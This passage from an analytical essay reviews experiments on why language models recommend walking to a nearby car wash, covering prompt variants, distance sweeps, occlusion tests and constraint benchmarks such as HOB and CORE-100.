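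Larger polls average out some of this noise. When Opper changed the distance to 50 yards, a trivial edit, 31 of 48 votes went to "walk". In a debate about a car wash two feet away, five of six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, at first preferred walking. Gemini 3.5 Flash pointed out that the car would stay behind, and the other five switched to "drive". Only one model had argued for driving, so they weren't following a majority. They also learned nothing new about where the car was, so a missing location probably didn't cause their first answers.

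Opus 4.7 changed its answer in the 50-metre debate too. Its explanation was that it had treated the trip as an ordinary errand, where only the person needs to move. This account of its own mistake may be no more than a plausible story, but it includes nothing about a car already being at the car wash.

A model that passes the original question and fails a fresh version may have memorised the original. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models sometimes answer a question correctly and fail a paraphrase with the same meaning, but that in many other cases they fail the original and pass the paraphrase. Memorising the original can't explain the second pattern, so some of what looks like memorisation may be sensitivity to wording. Telling the two apart for the car wash question would take many runs on several fresh versions. If a model did far better on the viral wording than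 on any of the others, memorisation would be the likelier explanation.

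## Supplying facts compared with making the model name the goal first

In February 2026, Jo compared two additions to the car wash prompt. One supplied the facts about Sarah and the Honda in her driveway. The other gave no facts about her but made the model work through the STAR steps (situation, task, action, result).

Jo asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the 100-metre question 20 times per condition. Jo used each addition together with a role description that instructed the model to act as an expert adviser, think carefully and consider all relevant factors.

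| System prompt | Replies recommending "drive" |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Role | 0 of 20 |
| Role and facts about the user | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Role and four steps | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Role, four steps and facts | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Role, four steps, facts and retrieved context | 20 of 20 (100%) |

The retrieved context in the last row added that the car needed a wash after a road trip.

In the main comparison, the model gave 17 correct replies with the steps and 6 with the facts. Jo tested this difference with Fisher's exact test. If the 23 correct replies had fallen at random across the 40 trials, a split at least this uneven would have come up about once in a thousand times (p = 0.001), so the steps almost certainly helped this model more than the facts did. Jo puts the advantage at 2.83 times (17 divided by 6), but its size is less clear because the 95% confidence intervals for the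 rate of correct replies are wide. They run from 64% to 95% with the steps and from 15% to 52% with the facts.

The differences at the bottom of the table are too small to interpret. Jo credits the facts with 10 percentage points on top of the steps and the retrieved context with another 5, but these are differences of only two replies and one reply. Two batches of 20 from the same prompt could easily differ by that much. Jo also ran the 95% condition about six days after the others.

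If missing context were the main cause of the errors, stating that the car was in the driveway should have prevented most of them, yet 14 of the 20 replies still failed. Uncertainty about the car's location was therefore not the main cause of this model's errors. The facts probably did help a little, since an increase from 0 to 6 correct replies would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. A profile that mentioned the Honda without saying where it was would have shown whether the location helped or just the extra mention of a car.

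Most of the failed replies were about the short distance, and about a fifth included the argument that walking saves fuel or is better for the environment. They don't read as advice for a preliminary trip on foot, which a defender of the missing-context account could say is still possible when the car is in the driveway.

### What the steps may have changed

Jo attributes the gain to the Task step. The Task line was mainly about the car in all 17 correct replies and about the person in all three failures. If the wording of that line were unrelated to whether the reply was correct, the chance of the three person-centred lines matching exactly the three failures would be 1 in 1,140.

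So the wording and the verdict are linked, but the link doesn't show which influenced the other. The Task line may have made the model more likely to answer "drive", as Jo thinks. Or a model already likely to answer "drive" may have been more likely to describe the task as moving the car. To find out, a researcher could write the Task line for the model, about the car in some trials and the person in others, and let it finish the reply.

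The steps also do more than make the model name a goal. The Action step prompts the model for the action that achieves the task, which is close to telling it to check whether walking would work. Jo didn't test the Task step alone, so the 85% is the result for the whole set of steps.

The role description is a rough control for reply length. It raised the median response time from 4.6 to 7.6 seconds, close to the 7.9 seconds of the condition with steps, and Jo attributes the increase to longer replies. The score stayed at zero, so extra text and general advice to think carefully were evidently not enough. But a model can give its recommendation first and then defend it at length, so this control doesn't show whether the steps helped because of their content or because they came before the recommendation.

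After each failed or unclear reply, Jo asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" The model then corrected itself in at least 95% of cases in the three failing conditions without the steps. This is evidence against missing knowledge, because the model could use the fact once someone pointed to it. However, Jo acknowledges that the question nearly gives away the answer, and suggests that "Are you sure?" would better test whether the model can find its own mistake.

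Jo also describes a "recovery paradox", in which wrong replies that used the steps were harder to correct, supposedly because the model had already built a structured case for walking. This claim is based on only four wrong replies. The model corrected two of the three it gave with the steps alone, but not the one it gave with both the steps and the facts.

### The same prompts on Qwen models

The advantage of the steps did not carry over to a smaller model. For *Committed Before Reasoning*, published in July 2026, Jo ran five of the six February conditions on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. With the steps, all 40 sampled replies recommended walking, 20 with thinking on and 20 with it off. With no system prompt, 85% of replies recommended walking in each mode.

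Mentioning the driveway didn't help Qwen3-8B either. With the facts in the prompt, it recommended walking in all 20 replies with thinking off and in 17 of 20 with thinking on. This is stronger evidence against the missing-context account than the Claude result, where the facts produced a moderate gain.

In one of the replies with steps, the model reasoned first and still failed. In its thinking, it compared walking speed, weather and effort. It briefly considered that the car might already be near the car wash, which is the kind of assumption the missing-context account describes, but moved on without settling the point. The visible answer filled in the four steps and recommended walking. *Committed Before Reasoning* suggests that the format's Action slot makes the model commit to a verdict early. But the prompt that worked on Claude had the same slot, so the slot alone can't be the cause.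 Finding out whether Qwen had settled on "walk" before it wrote the steps would require measurements inside the model.

Thinking made little difference here, and the share of wrong recommendations stayed between 85% and 100% in every condition. An earlier run had suggested a larger benefit because Jo had capped replies at 1,024 tokens. The cap cut off 31 replies before they reached a verdict, so they did not count as wrong. The apparent benefit disappeared when Jo raised the cap to 4,096.

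Wang's *The Car Wash Problem*, a post on the Hugging Face forum, reports the reverse of the Claude ranking. Qwen3-14B passed 4 of 20 runs with the steps, 16 with the facts and 15 with no system prompt. The post lists Qwen3-14B as first author, and some of its figures are inconsistent. It gives the same confidence interval for 15 out of 20 as for 16 out of 20. It also reports that the model explicitly identified the constraint in only 5% of the runs with no system prompt, although 75% of those runs passed. The reversal is a reason to repeat the experiment, but it can't support a conclusion about either explanation.

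### The steps inside a longer prompt

Jo's second study, from March 2026, began after InterviewMate, the coaching product that had once answered "drive", started sometimes giving the wrong answer, "walk". Its system prompt still contained the four steps, but it had grown to more than 60 lines as Jo added rules about style, length and the use of numbers.

Jo compared the long prompt with the 10-line prompt from the first study, this time on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with thinking off. The short prompt scored 20 out of 20, and 100 out of 100 in a larger check. The long prompt scored 0 out of 20 with one user profile and 6 out of 20 with another. Jo didn't run Sonnet 4.6 without the steps, so the newer model may explain the perfect score as much as the steps do.

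Jo attributes the collapse to the order of the reply. Instructions such as "Lead with specifics" supposedly make the model state its conclusion first, so the steps come too late to change it. The main evidence is the reply from a separate manual test of the product at 50 metres. It opened with "Short answer: Walk.", went through the steps, acknowledged the constraint, and ended by recommending driving. It described the task as getting the car washed efficiently, and the action as walking there first "to confirm" and then driving the car over.

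The walk "to confirm" resembles the preliminary trips in Wunderlich's test, which may have been justifications added after the answer. Here the model did mention the trip after giving its verdict, and the trip makes "walk" compatible with an action that requires driving.

The reply is evidence against missing knowledge and is consistent with early commitment, but it doesn't rule out pattern matching, because a learned association could have produced the opening "Walk" before any reasoning began. The model did correct its first answer, but the correction may come too late for someone reading the answer as it appears or listening to a coach during a live interview.

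### Testing the ordering explanation

The long prompt differs from the short one in much more than order. It casts the model as a candidate in a job interview, supplies a work history and requires exact figures. It also sets a length of 30 to 60 words for most answers, which leaves little room for four steps. The model may have skipped the steps, and if it did, the order of the reply had little to do with the failure.

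The prompt's wording supports the ordering explanation less than Jo suggests. Jo cites "Point first" as one of the instructions responsible, but the phrase does not appear in the full prompt in the appendix. The other instruction, in full, is "Lead with specifics, not generalities". This is advice to be concrete, and a model could follow it without opening with a verdict. The long prompt even has a more helpful Task step, which covers the "goal or constraint", whereas the short prompt's step covers only what needs to be accomplished.

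The results for the two user profiles are also hard to explain by order. Both profiles were used with the same instructions, yet one scored 0 out of 20 and the other 6 out of 20, a gap that chance would produce about 2% of the time. Jo suggests that the first profile, which was full of detail about AI engineering, drew the model further into its role as a candidate. If so, the prompt's content affected the answer even when the instructions about order stayed the same.

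The scored replies allow a more direct check. If the failures resembled "Short answer: Walk.", most of them should mention the constraint somewhere after the wrong verdict. Jo's scoring program looked for such mentions and found none in the 20 replies with the first profile. It found seven with the second:

| Replies with the second profile | Mentioned the constraint | Did not mention it |
|---|---|---|
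| Recommended driving | 2 | 4 |
| Failed | 5 | 9 |

Across both profiles, 34 replies failed, and 29 of them never mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. So at most five failures can have followed the pattern of Jo's example. In the other 29, the model could still have committed to an answer early and written only what supported it. Those failures could equally have come from pattern matching, or from the model ignoring the steps.

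The four replies that recommended driving without mentioning the constraint may have reached the right answer for a reason other than the constraint. Li and colleagues found that most of the prompting fixes they tried did not make models more responsive to whether a constraint applies.

These small counts depend on how accurately the scoring program classified the replies. In the first study, Jo began by searching for the words "walk" and "drive". This gave every condition a score of zero, because any reply that discussed both options counted as ambiguous. Jo then wrote 14 patterns for recommending driving and 9 for recommending walking. When both kinds matched, a reply counted as recommending one option only if that option had at least twice as many matches as the other.

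*Committed Before Reasoning*, the July study, also began with a pattern-based scorer, which disagreed with human labels on 20 of 32 new test cases, mostly because it missed recommendations. Jo replaced it with a language model acting as judge, which agreed with people on 62 of 64 cases. Scoring errors are unlikely to explain the gap between 0 out of 20 and 100 out of 100, but they could easily change the counts of two, four and five in the table.

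Both Claude studies also tested only one question on one family of models. A cleaner test of the ordering explanation would keep the 10-line prompt and add one sentence telling the model to give its recommendation first.

### Experiments that change only the order

One of the cleanest tests of this kind on another task comes from hardware design. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave models a specification and a piece of circuit code and asked whether the code was correct or buggy. Each reply had separate fields for the verdict and the reason. Mahmud varied the order of the fields and, separately, whether the prompt told the model to trace the code step by step.

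Putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by an average of 8 percentage points across the three models in this comparison, without any instruction to trace the code. Adding that instruction while keeping the verdict first tripled the length of the output and lowered accuracy by 1 point. The extra reasoning helped only when it came before the verdict, and the two changes together gained about 7 points more than the sum of their separate effects.

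These averages probably overstate the benefit for models in general, because Mahmud chose three models that had already improved with both changes combined. Models that already reason at length changed little.

Mahmud also found 15 verdict-first replies in which the explanation contradicted the verdict, much like "Short answer: Walk." In one, Google's Gemma 4 labelled a module correct and then explained why it was buggy. The models got all 15 right when they gave the reason first. But the 12 models in the full benchmark gave 384 wrong verdicts in the verdict-first format, so at most 4% of the errors came with a contradiction. An early verdict can evidently cause errors without a visible contradiction. This makes the 29 silent failures in Jo's study weaker evidence against the ordering explanation than they first appear, though they still don't support it.

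A much larger effect appears in arithmetic. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, asked models to find several numbers hidden in a long passage and put them into a formula. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B was right 91.8% of the time when it reasoned first and 29.4% when it answered first.

This drop has a simpler cause than early commitment to an attractive answer. The model does the calculation in its written steps, so answering first means answering before the calculation is done. The car wash question needs only one inference and no calculation. A model that fails it when answering first may also need the written steps, but the arithmetic result can't show that the model acted on a salient cue before considering the constraint.

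On some tasks, it hardly matters whether a model answers or reasons first. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) compared the two orders on fact-checking. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.7% with the verdict first and 72.5% with the justification first, while Qwen3-8B scored 89.5% and 88.0%. Reasoning first can even make an answer worse. *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (2026) describes models that judged images correctly when they answered first but gave wrong answers when they reasoned first. In one example, the model identified star anise in a picture of a biryani, then reverted to the usual answer because of its background knowledge of regional cooking.

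Telling a model to answer first doesn't guarantee that it will. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) asked 29 open-weight models to give only the final answer to school maths problems, with no working. The models still answered at length a third of the time, and long answers often contained reasoning. To get a direct answer, the researchers wrote its opening themselves and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens.

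The choice of method changed the results considerably. Ariel and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen4-Max on competition maths problems with its reasoning mode off. Written reasoning raised its score by 2.7 points compared with answers they had only asked the model to keep short, and by 16.0 points compared with forced answers.

The ordering explanation of the car wash failures has the same difficulty. Jo infers from the long prompt that the model stated its conclusion first, but shows that order in only the one manual reply. For *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo tried to score whether each reply answered before reasoning, but dropped the measure when it reached only 82.8% in validation. Li and colleagues took their log-odds for the car wash from a forced answer, but had no matching condition in which the same models wrote their reasoning first.

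## Varying the distance while the constraint stays the same

Forcing a model to answer immediately leaves out its written reasoning but allows a very precise experiment. Li and colleagues tested 14 distances to the car wash, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, each about twice the one before. At each distance, they measured how strongly each of their seven open-weight models leaned towards "walk".

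Driving is the right answer at every distance, because the car always has to be at the car wash. For comparison, the researchers ran the same distances with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense nearby and driving makes sense far away. They scored each prompt with the log-odds of "walk", written as a difference:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

If the need for the car decides the answer, distance shouldn't matter, and the car wash scores should form a flat line below zero. Li and colleagues call this *gating*. If the constraint only adds some weight towards "drive", the car wash curve should look like the coffee shop curve moved down by a constant amount, δ:

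s(car wash) ≈ s(coffee shop) + δ, where δ is negative

The table shows both predictions for an invented model, with δ set at −5.

| Distance | Coffee shop | Car wash, if the constraint decides | Car wash, if the constraint adds weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | +9 | −6 | +4 |
| 100 m | +7 | −6 | +2 |
| 1 km | +3 | −6 | −2 |
| 10 km | −2 | −6 | −7 |
| 100 km | −6 | −6 | −11 |

The last column is the subtraction that describes underweighting, but the cue's pull now weakens with distance. A third possibility is that the constraint has no influence, as in the strict form of early commitment, in which case the car wash curve would match the coffee shop curve.

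### The measured curves

At 100 metres, six of the seven models preferred "walk" on every phrasing, and larger models were not reliably better. Within Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the average score was +13.8 for the 4B model, +4.7 for the 8B, +12.0 for the 14B and +5.9 for the 32B.

The researchers repeated the experiment with two errands of the same kind, filling the tank at a petrol station 50 metres away and replacing a flat tyre at a shop 80 metres away. Across all three errands, the six failing models answered 9 of 108 prompts correctly. They got none of the car wash prompts right and one in eight of the prompts for the other two errands.

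In every model, the car wash curve had the same S shape as the coffee shop curve. The correlation between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97 for the car wash, and was at least 0.80 in all 21 combinations of model and errand. The average shift for the car wash ranged from −2.0 to −10.1. The six failing models switched from "walk" to "drive" at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

These switching points make any single-distance test hard to interpret. At 100 metres, the invented model in the table answers "walk" to both questions, so it appears to ignore the constraint. At 1 kilometre, it answers "walk" for the coffee shop and "drive" for the car wash, so it appears to respect the constraint perfectly, even though it handles the constraint in the same way at both distances.

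The correlations are weaker evidence of a constant shift than they look, because a correlation measures whether two curves rise and fall together, not how steep they are. A car wash curve that fell only from −1 to −3 would be nearly flat and always on the side of "drive", yet it could correlate perfectly with a coffee shop curve that fell from +9 to −6. The stronger evidence against gating in the six failing models is that their curves cross zero. The shift is also only roughly constant, since the gap at 10 metres often differs from the model's average.

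Li and colleagues also varied a price and, in another test, the distance someone would have to carry a heavy purchase. The paired curves again had related shapes, though the correlations went as low as 0.51. In these tests, most models gave the right answer at every value because the shift was large enough to keep their curves on the correct side of zero.

In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers labelled two sweeps of this kind "correct reasoning" for Qwen3-4B because the curves were clearly apart. The current version more cautiously treats such answers as correct without gating, since a large enough shift produces right answers even if the model never treats the constraint as decisive.

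The earlier version also includes a sweep in which the description of a petrol station became more and more "car-related". Most models moved towards recommending it for a tyre repair, although the station didn't offer that service. So a non-numerical cue can also have a graded effect.

The strength of the cue also matters when models write their own answers. In the same paper's 500-prompt benchmark, 19 scenarios come in strong, medium and weak versions. As the cue weakened, average accuracy rose from 70.0% to 76.1% to 84.3%. The paper's earlier version had found no consistent trend and concluded that the cue and the constraint were not really competing. That analysis counted a question as correct only if all ten sampled answers were right. The newer analysis, whose result fits the sweep better, counts individual answers and compares versions of the same scenarios.

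### How GPT-OSS-120B gets the answer right

GPT-OSS-120B, the one model that preferred "drive" at 100 metres, answered 16 of 18 prompts correctly across the three errands. Someone who saw only those answers would probably conclude that it understood the constraint.

Its coffee shop curve suggests a different explanation. For coffee 10 metres away, the model scored only +0.9, which means it gave walking a probability of about 71%. Most people would consider driving 10 metres for coffee absurd. The average shift for the car wash is about −2.5, so the car wash score at 10 metres should be close to:

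+0.9 − 2.5 = −1.6

That is odds of about 5 to 1 in favour of driving. The score falls further as the distance grows, so the model answers "drive" at every distance. With a more ordinary preference for walking, say +5 at 10 metres, the same shift would leave the score at +2.5, and the model would answer "walk".

A large shift in response to the constraint doesn't explain why GPT-OSS-120B succeeds, since its shift is near the small end of the range and at least one failing model's is four times as large. But the raw shifts don't show which model the constraint affects more strongly, because some models give more extreme probabilities in general. For example, a shift of 2.5 in a model whose scores vary by 5 is proportionally larger than a shift of 10 in a model whose scores vary by 30. Dividing each shift by the height of the model's coffee shop curve would give a fairer comparison.

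Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-OSS-120B works in the same way as the others, with the two terms balanced differently. They base this on its car wash curve, which still falls with distance (a correlation of 0.92). But the model meets one of the two conditions for gating, since its score stays below zero throughout. It fails only the condition that the curve be flat, and that condition may be too strict. A long distance is another reason to drive, so a model that fully accounted for the constraint could still become more confident as the distance grew.

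People would probably also choose "drive" more often at 10 kilometres than at 50 metres, where 71.5% chose it in the survey that Wunderlich commissioned. That increase would not show that the people who chose "drive" at 50 metres had failed to understand why the car was needed. GPT-OSS-120B's weak preference for walking to the coffee shop is better evidence about the model than the slope of its car wash curve.

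Its success also depends on how the researchers collected the answers. The model was right in only one of Wunderlich's ten runs. In the 500-prompt benchmark, where models write out their answers, it had the lowest accuracy of 14 models on questions where the constraint is present.

### Removing the distance or the goal from the prompt

Li and colleagues also tested the two parts of the question by *occlusion*, which means hiding or replacing a phrase and measuring how much the score changes. They replaced either the distance or the goal (getting the car cleaned) with a mask, neutral wording, or wording that contradicted the original.

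All three replacements of the distance moved every model towards "drive". Changing the goal usually moved them less, sometimes towards "walk" and sometimes towards "drive". In the earlier version of the paper, the researchers highlighted this difference, reporting that the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much causal influence as the goal.

That range applies only to contradicting replacements. With neutral wording, the ratio runs from 1.2 to 19. The figures for four of the models show how much the choice matters:

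| Model | Neutral: distance | Neutral: goal | Ratio | Contradicting: distance | Contradicting: goal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −14.9 | +7.5 | 2.0 | −30.3 | +3.5 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | −5.0 | +0.7 | 7.1 | −30.3 | +0.8 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | −17.1 | +0.9 | 19.0 | −23.8 | +0.7 | 32.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −2.7 | +2.3 | 1.2 | −7.7 | +0.8 | 9.3 |

For Qwen3.5-27B, the distance looks nine times as influential as the goal under one method and about equally influential under the other.

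Contradicting a short distance presumably means describing the car wash as far away, which adds a reason to drive instead of just removing a reason to walk. That would inflate the effect of the distance. The ratios are also unstable because the effects of the goal are often close to zero. Dividing a distance effect of 30 by 0.8 instead of 0.4 halves the ratio, although a difference of 0.4 is tiny next to 30.

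The current version therefore treats occlusion as qualitative evidence and bases its conclusions on the sweeps. This is a sensible change, because the sweeps don't depend on a choice of replacement text. Replacing the goal with neutral text did move all six failing models towards "walk", by between 0.6 and 7.5, which is some evidence that the goal affects their answers. That fits the sweeps, where the car wash errand lowered the score in every model.

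The researchers also replaced individual words of the goal in Qwen3-4B. Some words pushed towards "walk" and others towards "drive", and the effects roughly cancelled. They took this as a sign that the model relied on keyword associations rather than an inference from the whole phrase. But masking the whole goal moved the same model by +4.9, an effect larger than the sum of the single-word effects. The model may have combined the words into something like a goal, or masking several words at once may have disturbed it more. With one model and no further control, the test doesn't favour either explanation.

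The sweep figures also changed between versions. The earlier version covered six models, without GPT-OSS-120B, and gave average shifts of −1.9 to −13.4 and switching points from about 800 metres to 3 kilometres. Two of its rows may have been swapped. Qwen3-14B scores +12.0 at 100 metres but only +2.4 at 10 metres, which would mean its preference for walking is weaker when the car wash is closer. Qwen3.5-27B scores +2.2 at 100 metres and +12.8 at 10 metres. A figure caption in the same version describes Qwen3-14B as the model with the strongest preference for walking at short distances.

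### What a constant shift can separate

In the sweeps, none of the six failing models checks whether walking would work and then rules it out, because a model that did so would never answer "walk" at 10 metres. The car wash errand still lowers the curves of all seven models, so none of them bases its answer on distance alone. A score of zero out of ten is therefore compatible with a constraint that has a real but insufficient effect, although Wunderlich wrote of the 33 models with no correct runs that the right answer "isn't accessible to them".

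Underweighting and pattern matching over several cues both fit the curves well. Suppose the model has learned to associate short distances with "walk" and mentions of cars and car washes with "drive". If it adds up these associations, the words about the car will lower the score by about the same amount at every distance. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, combines evidence this way without any representation of what a car wash is for. The equation for the shift is the same whether δ stands for a constraint the model worked out or for a few words it associates with driving.

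The coffee shop comparison can't separate these explanations, because the two errands differ in more than the constraint. The car wash prompts mention a car, while a trip for coffee needn't involve one, so some or all of the shift could come from the word "car". A sweep with the gift card errand would be a better control, since the destination would be the same. Another would be to state that the car is already at the car wash. If the model works out what the errand requires, its curve should then move back up towards its coffee shop curve, but if it relies on associations, the curve should stay low or drop further, because the prompt would mention the car more often.

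The missing-context account makes the more specific prediction that the gap between the coffee and car-wash scores will be large at short distances and almost disappear at long ones. Suppose a model assumes, nine times out of ten, that the trip to the car wash doesn't need the car, and otherwise applies the constraint strictly. At short distances it answers "walk" for the car wash 90% of the time, a log-odds score of +2.2, however strongly it prefers walking for coffee. At a distance where it answers "walk" for coffee only 1% of the time, it does so for the car wash 0.9% of the time, a gap of only about 0.1 in log-odds.

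The same calculation gives a limit for every failing model. To prefer "walk" at short distances, a model must treat the car as unneeded more than half the time, which keeps the gap at long distances below about 0.7. The measured gaps average at least 2.0 and are roughly constant, which counts against this version of the account. The account could allow a larger gap at long distances if the assumption that the car isn't needed depended on distance, since nobody walks 20 kilometres to check the queue at a car wash. But the assumption would then have to weaken at exactly the rate that keeps the two curves parallel.

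### No reasoning before the scored answer

The researchers scored a forced answer, so the models could not reason in writing first, and the sweeps measure only their immediate leaning. In every failing model, that leaning changed with distance, so the constraint was not settling the answer. A model allowed to write first could still work out the constraint, and its answer might then stay the same at every distance.

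The curves also don't show that the information is missing inside the model. In the study where they proposed the routing explanation, Li and colleagues could tell from the internal activity of two of the models from the sweep, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B, whether a constraint applied.

Evidence on whether written reasoning helps is mixed. Jo's four steps helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 but not Qwen3-8B, which is also in the sweep. In the earlier version of their paper, Li and colleagues found that when they switched off thinking in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of benchmark questions it answered correctly in all ten attempts fell from 74.6% to 58.4%.

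They also read DeepSeek R1's written reasoning on 50 questions. In 26 cases it named the hidden constraint and used it, and 23 of those answers were right. In 18 cases it never mentioned the constraint, and 8 answers were right. In the other 6 it named the constraint but didn't use it, and 1 answer was right. Averaged over many runs, a mixture of responses that use the constraint and responses that don't could produce a curve that falls with distance, even if the model applied the constraint strictly whenever it used it.

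Repeating the sweep with written reasoning would require sampling many replies at each distance and would lose some precision, because a hundred replies can't distinguish odds of a thousand to one from odds of a million to one. But researchers could sort the replies by whether they mention the constraint before the recommendation. If the replies that do so recommend driving at every distance, while the rest follow the coffee shop curve, the model is checking the constraint on some runs and missing it on others. If the share of "walk" answers falls with distance even among replies that mention the constraint first, the model is giving it too little weight.

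## Removing the constraint to see whether the answer changes

GPT-OSS-120B passed the car wash question in the distance sweeps largely because it had little preference for walking. Other models may pass because they favour the cautious option in any question of this kind. Removing the need for the car, as in the gift card version, can reveal both tendencies because walking becomes the sensible answer.

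Li and colleagues, who ran those sweeps, score such pairs with selectivity:

S = pA − pR

Here pA and pR are the rates at which a model picks the constraint-respecting action in the constraint-present and constraint-absent versions. In their test of 100 paired scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 picked it every time when the constraint was present and 18% of the time when it was absent:

S = 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82

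A model that always picks the cautious action has a selectivity (S) of zero, and so does one that chooses at random. If both versions count equally, accuracy over the pairs is (1 + S)/2. Opus 4.6 scores 91% on this measure, compared with 100% on the constraint-present versions alone.

### Broader sets of questions

The car wash question could be an isolated case, so Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts about everyday matters such as shopping, travel and moving house. Most combine a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, with a fact that rules out the answer the cue suggests. In one, someone wants the quickest way to get a 500-pound gun safe upstairs and asks whether to carry it alone or hire movers.

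Fourteen models averaged 80.3% on HOB, but only 61.5% on questions where an object has to be present, as the car does at the car wash. The car wash error therefore extends to other questions, but models make far fewer mistakes on most other kinds of hidden constraint. In the paper's first version, presence questions were the hardest whether the misleading cue was a short distance or a saving of time. This suggests the short distance explains only part of the difficulty.

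Tang's boat and rental car examples come from BrainBench, a set of 100 questions that covers 20 kinds of mistake with five questions each. The models averaged 40% on the presence questions, which tied for the hardest category, but their scores varied widely. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini got none right, while Claude Opus 4.6 got 73%.

These percentages are based on few answers. Tang describes ten runs per question, but the results count 300 responses per model, which is three runs of 100 questions. Each model would then have given 15 answers to the presence questions. With extended thinking, GPT-5.4's score on them rose by 13 points, or two more right answers, and Opus 4.6's fell by 7 points, or one fewer.

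Tang also translated the whole benchmark into Chinese, and average accuracy fell by only 2.6 points, so the errors can't depend much on particular English phrases. A model could still have learned from Chinese text, as well as English, that short distances go with walking.

BrainBench scores each question on its own and has no versions with the constraint removed. In several of the questions that Tang quotes, the right answer is the less convenient option, such as sailing the boat 100 metres or phoning the internet provider instead of searching online when the connection is down. A model that tended to reject convenient options would get these right without taking the constraint into account. Tang also had no human comparison group, so it is an assumption that people find the questions easy.

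### Pairs that differ in one fact

HOB includes partner versions without the constraint for 132 of its scenarios, but these can change more than the constraint. The partner of the gun safe question asks for the quickest way to move a desk lamp upstairs and drops the two options. The answer key expects the person to carry the lamp but also accepts hiring movers, so it is unclear what would count as a mistake.

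Li and colleagues then built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios with smaller edits, such as changing "couch" to "lamp". Each scenario also has two longer versions. One adds a clause stating the constraint, and the other adds an irrelevant clause.

Li and colleagues checked the scenarios with 22 trained raters, who chose between the same actions as the models. In the first round, 54 of 100 candidate scenarios passed. The researchers rewrote or replaced the rest, and it took two more rounds to reach 100. On the final set, the raters picked the action that respected the constraint 96.5% of the time when the constraint was present and 9.8% of the time when it was absent.

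Those figures somewhat overstate the raters' performance, because the same ratings determined which scenarios stayed in the set. The raters had also seen earlier versions of 40 scenarios. A new group of people would probably score a little lower.

In July 2026, ten models answered each of the 400 prompts seven times, with no system prompt. They had to choose one of two options, and a fixed rule was used to extract their choice. The last three columns of the table count scenarios by the model's most frequent answer to each version.

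| | pA | pR | Selectivity | Follows the constraint | Over-applies it | Misses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 88 | 12 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 84 | 13 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 82 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 81 | 19 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 80 | 19 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 71 | 23 | 6 |
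| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 64 | 26 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 66 | 19 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 63 | 29 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 41 | 39 | 19 |
| Human raters | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.87 | – | – | – |

Every model over-applied constraints in more scenarios than it missed them. Counting both versions instead of only the constraint-present one lowers each model's accuracy by 4 to 11 points and changes the ranking. Opus 4.6 drops from first on constraint-present questions to fourth on selectivity, while DeepSeek R1 rises from fifth to second.

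The over-application rates range from 12% to 39%. The raters' 10% is a better baseline than zero because a few people would hire help to move a lamp, which is wasteful but still gets the lamp moved. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 12% is so close to the raters' rate that it may not reflect a failure of reasoning, but Llama 4 Scout's 39% is much harder to explain that way.

Random sampling does little to explain Opus 4.6's errors. The model answered 95% of the prompts correctly all seven times and got each of the others wrong at least three times, so its errors are concentrated in particular scenarios.

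Li and colleagues used Claude to draft and repair the scenarios, which could also have biased the results, but neither Claude model scores highest. When the researchers leave out 17 scenarios from an early pilot, every model still scores higher on constraint-present accuracy than on the pairs.

### Where models miss the constraint

Most of the missed constraints were in 16 scenarios where an object has to be present. When the constraint was included, the ten models picked the right action 73% of the time in these scenarios, compared with about 98% in the other 84. Those 84 involve constraints such as a load too heavy to carry, a service that a place doesn't offer, or a procedure that has to come first.

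The clearest case is GPT-5.4, which got 47% of the constraint-present presence questions right and made no errors on any other kind. Llama 4 Scout got only 28% of the presence questions right, but it also missed about a third of the constraints on what someone or something is able to do. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all the presence questions right.

Over-application is spread more evenly across the five kinds of constraint. Models picked the constraint-respecting action in 19% to 28% of their answers to the versions without the constraint, and the rate was lowest for presence. The two errors therefore seem to have partly different causes. A model that tended to ignore presence constraints and over-apply all the others would also produce this pattern, but GPT-5.4 scored 47% on presence, so it doesn't consistently ignore that constraint.

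The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 16 presence scenarios, and Li and colleagues describe the breakdown as exploratory. But the gap in missed constraints is large, with a 95% confidence interval of 17 to 33 percentage points. It is also consistent with the lower presence scores on HOB, which used different wording and let models answer freely.

### Stating the constraint

The two longer versions of each CORE-100 scenario separate the effect of stating the constraint from the effect of adding any clause of that length.

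Stating the constraint raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 percentage points more than the irrelevant clause did. The difference was 12 points for GPT-OSS-120B, 11 for Qwen3-32B and 7 for GPT-5.4. For Opus 4.6, which had no errors to correct, it was −1. Adding the irrelevant clause to the original question changed accuracy by between −2.3 and +0.1 points, so extra text had almost no effect on its own.

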